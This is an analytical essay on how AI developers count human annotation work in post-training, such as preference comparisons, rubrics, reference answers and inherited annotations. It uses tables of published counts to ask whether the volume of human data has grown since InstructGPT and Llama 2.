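Much of the human work in newer training methods goes into preparing problems and ways to score them. "Pretraining consumes documents, while posttraining consumes tasks," as Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, puts it. He writes for Open Athena, which develops open models. In his account, a task for reinforcement learning needs four parts:

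1. A world, such as a copy of a software project and everything needed to run it.
2. An intent, such as a request to fix a particular bug.
3. Tools with which the model can act, such as a command line.
4. A grader that determines how well the model did.

The model attempts the task repeatedly, and the system restores the starting conditions between attempts, but someone has to build the task first. Hall compares this work to manufacturing because the necessary information often doesn't exist yet.

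His main example is SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software. SWE-bench started with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 public projects. Only 11,407 had been accepted, were linked to a description of the problem, and changed a test that could serve as the grader. Only 2,294 of these could be made to run properly. OpenAI later hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500. A further audit of some of those tasks found problems that made about a sixth of all 500 unusable.

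SWE-bench is a test, but developers who turn software projects into training tasks face the same difficulties. If a developer trained a model on 500 such tasks, it could truthfully report using no human comparisons. That report would leave out the programmers who wrote the original code and bug reports, the researchers who made the tasks run, and the 93 reviewers, who also examined 1,199 tasks that didn't make the final set.

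People often write a rubric, or list of criteria, for a model to use in scoring answers that software can't check. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) has 101 prompts with 20 to 43 criteria each, so between 2,020 and 4,343 in total. One expert wrote each prompt and its criteria, a second suggested changes until both were satisfied, and a third made final adjustments. A model can apply the finished criteria to any number of answers, so the number of criteria is a poor guide to how many scores they will produce.

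Reference answers, which graders compare with a model's work, can require even more effort. GDPval has one for each of its 1,320 tasks, which take professionals seven hours on average. At that rate, the answers represent about 9,240 hours of work. Patwardhan and colleagues based the tasks on work the experts had done in their jobs, so some of those hours may predate the project.

Rubrics that models draft and people correct are harder to classify. For *Xpertbench* (2026), experts developed model drafts into detailed criteria, usually 15 to 40 per task. At least one other expert reviewed each set, and senior experts checked about 30 percent of the tasks again. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of editing PowerPoint files, also used models for the drafts. Six people spent about 150 hours in total revising them and checking each other's revisions. Calling these rubrics "synthetic" would leave out that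 work, but they aren't entirely "human-written" either, because models drafted them.

A count of "human-reviewed" tasks should also state when the review took place. The final version of *OfficeTown* (2026) has 406 office tasks, of which 394 have feedback from a human expert and 12 were reviewed only by a model. But the researchers adapted some tasks and rubrics and selected criteria after the experts had finished. They state that these changes did not count as a new round of human review, so the experts may not have seen the final wording.

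### Annotations inherited from other models

When a developer trains a model on another model's answers, the new model learns some of what human annotators taught the older one, so the developer benefits indirectly from their annotations. For instance, DeepSeek-V3 labelled the helpfulness pairs for R1, but may itself have been trained on human preferences.

HelpSteer3-Preference contains new human judgements of 40,476 pairs of answers, which Wang and colleagues generated with 17 models from six developers. The count leaves out any human annotations used to train those models. Ten of them came from Google and Mistral, neither of which has published how much human preference data it used for them.

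Another of the 17 models was NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4 340B Instruct, which had been trained on HelpSteer2's ratings and on conversations generated by Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral also generated some of the answers in HelpSteer3-Preference. Human annotations made for Mixtral could therefore have influenced the dataset through both Mixtral's answers and Nemotron's.

Adding each earlier model's annotations to the total would count the same work more than once, as it does for reused datasets. Splitting those annotations among the later models doesn't solve the problem either. If one developer trains model B on 10,000 answers from model A, and another trains model C on a million, C has not necessarily learned 100 times as much of the annotators' judgement, because some of the answers may repeat what it had already learned from ordinary text. There is no accepted method for converting a model's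 answers back into a number of human annotations, and the original number is often unknown.

The best a developer can do is list the models and datasets it used, with any known counts for each, so that readers can trace the human work to its source.

### Do missing counts hide the people behind them?

Chalkidis argues that the published counts leave out human work. In early reports, developers described who their annotators were and how they were hired, but in later ones they disclose very little about either. He calls this "labor obfuscation", borrowing another researcher's term. In his view, it hides both the work and its importance to the finished models, much as shoppers seldom learn about the people who made their clothes. He cites journalists' reports since 2023 that companies have outsourced this kind of data work around the world, mainly to poorer countries, and says that developers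 do not acknowledge this in their documents.

He himself suggests that some counts may be missing because developers used less human data. If so, a developer that says nothing about annotators could have far less to hide than this argument suggests.

But the reply doesn't show that the work has disappeared. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, even though these companies had access to the strongest models. The hiring is good evidence that they wanted human data, but we can't tell from it how much they collected or whether they used it for training or testing.

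A missing count is also weak evidence that a developer meant to hide it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that academic papers often omit annotators' pay and training, even though academics usually have no commercial secrets to protect. They warn that a missing description doesn't prove researchers neglected the practice. Similarly, a missing count doesn't prove that a developer used many annotators or that it used none.

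Chalkidis's concern is strongest about working conditions, which matter whether a developer employs 500 people or 50,000. Publishing an annotation count would not resolve that concern. Meta's table for Llama 2 gives the exact number of comparisons, but not the number of workers, their hours or their pay. A developer could disclose all three even for a project that produced only a few hundred rubrics.

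### How each omission affects a count

| What the count leaves out | Documented case | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, practice and quality reviews | At least 74,240 reviews for the first HelpSteer | Too low |
| Discarded annotations | 38 percent of *Omni-Reward* samples; Llama 3.1 comparisons with weak preferences | Too low for work done, but accurate for data used |
| Repeated judgements of one item | Three ratings kept for each HelpSteer2 answer | Too low if the count is of items |
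| Judgements made to test models | At least 55,737 for Llama 2-Chat | Too low |
| Time and skill | 10 minutes for a WebGPT comparison, 10 to 20 hours for a ProfBench task | Not comparable |
| Tasks, rubrics and reference answers | 2,020 to 4,343 criteria for the 101 prompts in *ResearchRubrics* | Too low, and not comparable with counts of comparisons |
| The reuse of one piece of writing in several examples | Recombined demonstrations for InstructGPT | Too high |
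| The origin of borrowed annotations | Llama 2's combined total of 2.9 million comparisons | Too high if credited to one developer |
| Annotations behind other models' answers or labels | The 17 models that wrote answers for HelpSteer3-Preference | Too low for one model; too high if added up across models |

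## Do the counts show that the volume of human data has grown?

The counts show growth in only a few cases. Meta bought more comparisons almost every week while it developed Llama 2, and it probably bought even more for Llama 3. NVIDIA's human annotators made at least three times as many judgements for HelpSteer3 as for the first HelpSteer. But the counts can't show whether developers as a whole use more human data than they did in 2022, because none of the companies that Chalkidis audited has published a clearly defined count of human comparisons since Llama 2 in July 2023.

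### The main counts side by side

| Year | Developer and project | Count | Unit | Stage of filtering | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI, summarisation | 64,832 | Comparisons | Released data, low-confidence choices included | Stiennon and colleagues |
| 2021 | OpenAI, WebGPT | 21,548 | Comparisons | All collected, ties included | Nakano and colleagues |
| 2021 | OpenAI, WebGPT | 6,209 | Demonstrations, each a browsing session | All collected | Nakano and colleagues |
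| 2022 | OpenAI, InstructGPT | 33,207 | Rankings of four to nine answers | Training set, before removal of ties | InstructGPT paper |
| 2022 | OpenAI, InstructGPT | 12,725 | Demonstrations, some recombined | Training set | InstructGPT paper |
| 2022 | Anthropic | about 162,000 | Comparisons | After removal of the weakest preferences | Bai and colleagues |
| 2023 | Meta, Llama 2 | 1,418,091 | Comparisons | Weakest preferences included | Touvron and colleagues |
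| 2023 | Meta, Llama 2 | 27,540 | Demonstrations | All collected; rejections unclear | Touvron and colleagues |
| 2023 | NVIDIA, HelpSteer | 37,120 | Answers with one rating each | After removal of about 20% of prompts | HelpSteer paper |
| April 2024 | Meta, Llama 3 | over 10 million | "Human-annotated examples" | Not stated | Meta's model card |
| June 2024 | NVIDIA, Nemotron-4 | about 20,000 | Fine-tuning items and pairs of rated answers | Pairs counted after removal of about half of the annotations | *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* |
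| November 2024 | Allen Institute, Tülu 3 | 116,872 | Demonstrations that people wrote or edited, almost all borrowed | Used in training | Lambert and colleagues |
| 2025 | NVIDIA, HelpSteer3 | 40,476 | Pairs with three judgements each | After removal of pairs with strong disagreement, ties included | Wang and colleagues |

Five of these rows give the number of answer pairs that people compared directly. In order of date, the counts are 64,832, 21,548, about 162,000, 1,418,091 and 40,476. The number of demonstrations that developers commissioned more than doubled between InstructGPT and Llama 2, from 12,725 to 27,540. NVIDIA then used about 10,000 human-annotated fine-tuning items for Nemotron-4, but it doesn't specify whether people wrote the answers.

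No developer's report from 2026 adds a row to the table. Amazon commissioned no new annotation for Rufus-Air, DeepSeek described the human annotation for V4 only as "minimal", and Meta reported the number of physicians for Muse Spark but not the number of annotations.

### From 50,000 pairs to millions?

Chalkidis describes a rise from 50,000–200,000 pairs in the early work of OpenAI and Anthropic to "millions of pairs" in later projects such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5.

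The lower figure appears to be a number of prompts. For InstructGPT, he lists about 10,000 prompts from contractors and 41,000 from customers, which matches the 51,094 prompts in OpenAI's ranking dataset, including validation prompts. The rankings for these prompts convert to between 307,000 and 1.84 million pairwise comparisons before ties are removed. InstructGPT therefore probably had more comparisons than the top of the range he gives for early projects, and may have had more than Llama 2.

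Only Llama 2 supports the later figure, because Alibaba never published a count of human comparisons for Qwen2.5. Meta's own comparisons come to 1.4 million. The total reaches 2.9 million only with the public datasets Meta also used, which include the Anthropic comparisons already counted as early work.

### InstructGPT and Llama 2 in the same unit

The size of the increase from InstructGPT to Llama 2 depends on how OpenAI's rankings are counted:

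- **Prompts against comparisons.** Dividing Meta's 1,418,091 comparisons by OpenAI's 33,207 training prompts gives a 43-fold rise.
- **Comparisons against comparisons.** If every pair in a ranking counts, the rise is between 1.2-fold and 7.1-fold.
- **Comparisons against information.** If each ranking counts for the most information it could carry, the rise is between 2.3-fold and 9.3-fold.

The ranges are wide because OpenAI didn't publish how many answers contractors usually ranked. The table shows the result if they had always ranked the same number.

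| Answers per ranking | Rise in comparisons | Rise in maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.1-fold | 9.3-fold |
| 5 | 4.3-fold | 6.2-fold |
| 6 | 2.8-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 7 | 2.0-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 8 | 1.5-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 9 | 1.2-fold | 2.3-fold |

The 43-fold figure counts a ranking of nine answers the same as one choice between two, which greatly understates the work of OpenAI's contractors. But Meta's workers wrote a new message for almost every comparison, so Llama 2's data did cover roughly 43 times as many user messages as OpenAI's. Many of those messages were follow-up questions in the same conversation.

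Counting every pair in a ranking, by contrast, overstates the amount of human data, because the order of some pairs follows from the order of others. Llama 2's comparisons have no such overlap.

Information is the fairest measure of the three because it gives a long ranking more weight than a short one without counting implied results as new choices. A forced choice between two answers can carry at most one bit, so Llama 2's comparisons could carry up to 1.42 million bits. InstructGPT's training rankings could carry between 152,000 and 613,000 bits. By this measure, Llama 2 had between two and nine times as much preference data as InstructGPT.

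This is still a rough estimate. It uses the maximum for both datasets, but real judgements contain errors, and many of the later choices in Llama 2's data were between answers of similar quality. It also leaves out Meta's ratings of preference strength and OpenAI's scores from 1 to 7. Contractors ranked answers to another 17,887 prompts for validation, and including these would lower the range to between 1.5-fold and 6.1-fold.

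Human effort, measured by the number of answers judged, grew more than the information collected. Meta's workers judged about 2.8 million answers, two for each comparison, which is 9 to 21 times the 133,000 to 299,000 that OpenAI's contractors ranked in the training set. OpenAI's rankings therefore yielded more information for each answer read.

Anthropic's dataset is easier to compare with Llama 2's, because workers in both projects chose between two replies in a conversation. Meta's total is 8.8 times as large as Anthropic's. Some of that gap exists because Anthropic had removed the comparisons with the weakest preferences. If a third of Meta's comparisons had the weakest grade, removing them would leave about 945,000, or 5.8 times Anthropic's total.

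Meta clearly collected more preference data in 2023 than Anthropic did in 2022, and probably more than OpenAI did for InstructGPT. But these differences between companies don't show that the use of human data was growing, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how much it was collecting by 2023.

### Growth within one project

A rise within one project, or between versions of a model or dataset, is better evidence of growth than a difference between developers. When the same organisation does the counting, usually for a similar purpose, a higher number is more likely to mean more human work. Developers can differ in budget, task, unit of counting and filtering.

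Llama 2's weekly batches are the clearest case. They grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, all in the same unit.

This growth is normal for a project that starts small and hires people as it goes, and it can't be projected into the future. The batches grew by an average of 34 percent a week. At that rate, a single weekly batch would have contained about a trillion comparisons a year later. Growth was already slowing, as the batches grew 15-fold between the first and the seventh but threefold between the seventh and the fourteenth.

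Collection doesn't always speed up within a project, either. Anthropic collected about 86,000, 54,000 and 22,000 comparisons in its three phases, though the phases may have differed in length. Most of the decline came from red-teaming data, which Anthropic collected almost entirely in the first phase. Helpfulness comparisons rose from 44,000 to 52,000 before falling to 22,000.

### Growth from one version to the next

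Meta's model cards appear to show a large increase between versions. The Llama 2 card lists "over one million" new human-annotated examples, and the Llama 3 card, published nine months later, lists "over 10M". Ten million would be about seven times the exact Llama 2 count of 1,418,091.

But the Llama 3 card doesn't define an example or describe the ten million as new, so the possible increase depends on what Meta counted and on whether it included older data:

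| What the 10 million contains | New comparisons for Llama 3 | Compared with Llama 2's 1.42 million |
|---|---|---|
| New comparisons only | 10 million | 7.1 times |
| Comparisons, including Meta's own from Llama 2 | 8.6 million | 6.1 times |
| Single answers, two per comparison, all new | 5 million | 3.5 times |
| Single answers, including Meta's own comparisons from Llama 2 | 3.6 million | 2.5 times |
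| Single answers, including all 2.9 million comparisons used for Llama 2 | 2.1 million | 1.5 times |
| Single judgements, three per comparison, including all 2.9 million | 0.4 million | 0.3 times |
| Many prompts from people with answers from models | Unknown | Unknown |

Most of these readings imply growth, ranging from a modest increase to a sevenfold one. The reading that implies a fall is unlikely, because Meta's description of the work for Llama 3.1 doesn't mention three people judging each pair. The last row is harder to rule out. If most of the ten million were human prompts with model-written answers, the number of comparisons could have risen or fallen.

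Two other pieces of evidence suggest an increase but do not show how large it was. Chalkidis quotes Meta's statement that it improved "both the quantity and quality" of its pre-training and post-training data for Llama 3, but this includes synthetic data as well as human data. In Interconnects, Lambert estimated in 2024 that Meta had probably spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data for the final Llama 3.1 model, up from his estimate of at least $8 million for Llama 2.

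Lambert's figures are hard to reconcile with ten million new comparisons. His Llama 2 estimate implies a price of $5.60 per comparison, so ten million would have cost $56 million. The $10 million to $20 million he thought Meta spent would have bought between 1.8 million and 3.6 million. Meta may have paid less per comparison or spent more, and he based the estimate partly on Llama 2's numbers and partly on rumours. Still, the calculation is a reason to doubt the sevenfold reading.

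NVIDIA's HelpSteer series is smaller but much better documented. The headline count fell between the first two datasets, but the number of judgements NVIDIA kept rose each time, from about 37,000 to 64,000 ratings and then to 121,000 comparisons.

The last of those numbers is in a different unit, but under HelpSteer3's guidelines, each annotator was also supposed to rate both answers. If all three annotators did so for every pair, the dataset is based on about 243,000 ratings, 6.5 times as many as the first HelpSteer. This is growth within one developer's work over about a year and a half, but from a low base. Even the 121,000 comparisons are less than a tenth of Llama 2's total.

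The other large developers have no similar series. The Tülu series has complete counts, but its developers mostly chose from existing datasets, so a rise or fall in those counts reflects a change in the mixture rather than in how much people wrote.

### Why the drop to Nemotron-4 is not a trend

Nemotron-4 used 20,000 human-annotated items, about one-seventieth of the number of comparisons Meta had collected for Llama 2 a year earlier. This difference could support an argument that developers need less human data.

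The size of this drop also depends on the unit. HelpSteer2 has 10,681 pairs of answers, so the drop in pairs is 133-fold. But Meta probably had one person judge each comparison, while NVIDIA kept three ratings for each answer. The drop is 22-fold if Meta's count is compared with the 64,000 ratings that NVIDIA kept, and 11-fold if it is compared with the 128,000 that annotators made.

The gap is too large for counting rules alone to explain, however it is measured. NVIDIA instead generated most of its training data with models because, according to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, good human data is slow and expensive to collect. The report also describes existing datasets with permissive licences as increasingly inadequate for training the best models. NVIDIA used its human ratings to train a reward model, then used that model to judge hundreds of thousands of synthetic pairs.

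This was probably not a general decline, because the two counts differ by a factor of 500 and came out only two months apart. Meta announced its ten million human-annotated examples in April 2024, and NVIDIA published its count of 20,000 in June. In July, Meta described collecting new human comparisons in each of Llama 3.1's six rounds.

The 70-fold drop comes from comparing NVIDIA's number with Meta's earlier one. NVIDIA had not cut back from a larger programme. Its previous HelpSteer dataset had about 37,000 ratings, and its next one was larger than the one it used for Nemotron-4.

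The Allen Institute used GPT-4o to judge most of Tülu 3's preference pairs, and DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models when it trained V4. Both are signs that developers can do more with fewer human judgements. But showing a decline in the volume of human data would require counts from the same developers before and after they changed methods, and DeepSeek has published neither.

The human share of alignment data doesn't show whether the volume of human data has grown. Chalkidis notes that most alignment data is now synthetic, but this could be true whether human annotation grew or shrank. If a developer doubles its human annotations from 100,000 to 200,000 while increasing its synthetic examples from 100,000 to 1.8 million, the human share falls from 50 to 10 percent.

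### Who still publishes a count

The developers that publish counts may be the ones that buy the least human data. NVIDIA released the HelpSteer datasets and presented HelpSteer2's small size as an advantage. The Allen Institute publishes all of its post-training data on principle, and took most of the human data in it from other sources. OpenAI and Anthropic still hire human specialists but no longer publish totals.

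This kind of selection can make a growing total look like a falling one. Suppose four developers publish their counts in 2023. Two used a million annotations each and two used 20,000 each, so the average is 510,000. By 2025, the two that used a million have doubled their use but stopped publishing their counts, while the other two still publish and still use 20,000 each. The average published count has fallen to 20,000, although the real total has risen from 2.04 million to 4.04 million.

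The counts published since 2023 are consistent with this pattern, but also with a real decline. Large buyers sometimes publish their numbers, as Meta did with its 1.4 million comparisons and its ten million examples. A company may publish a high count to show how much it has invested, or a low one to show how efficient it is. Without the unpublished counts, we can't tell how much selective disclosure skews the published ones.

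Selection can also affect a single developer's record. NVIDIA gave full counts for the HelpSteer datasets it released, but no size for the "newly collected preference data" in Nemotron 3.5. Its published counts could therefore omit some of its later human annotation.

### Spending as a check

Spending on human data could reveal growth that the published counts miss. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang added up estimates of the 2024 revenue of major data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. The total was about 3.1 times the cost of computing for the final training runs of leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute most of the labelling growth to Mercor, whose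 revenue rose exceptionally fast from a very low level, and don't expect such rates to continue.

The 88-fold figure is not credible as growth in the whole market. Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. Even if all the companies together had earned $2 billion that year, an 88-fold rise would put the 2023 total at only $23 million, less than three times Lambert's estimate for Llama 2's preference data alone. The ratio of 3.1 is more plausible, but it compares a company's annual revenue from all its customers with computing costs that exclude experiments and everything else before the final training run.

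The revenue figures are still good evidence that demand for paid data work was high in 2024. They don't show that the number of annotations rose, because the price of an item can rise much faster than the number sold. Zhu and Kang assume that one high-quality item for reinforcement learning costs $100. At that price, the 600 training items for SkyRL-SQL, a small database model, would cost $60,000, compared with $360 for the computing power to train it. The $60,000 is an estimate of what the items would cost if people produced them, not a record of what the developer paid.

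A developer that moves from ordinary comparisons to expert tasks could therefore spend far more and report a lower count. For $8 million, it could buy roughly 1.4 million comparisons at about $5.60 each. If it spent $80 million on expert tasks at $100 each, it would get 800,000, or 44 percent fewer.

Forecasts of spending have the same limitation. *A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, predicts spending of more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030, partly for new work by human experts. But that sum would also include licences for existing private data, which a developer can buy without commissioning any annotations.
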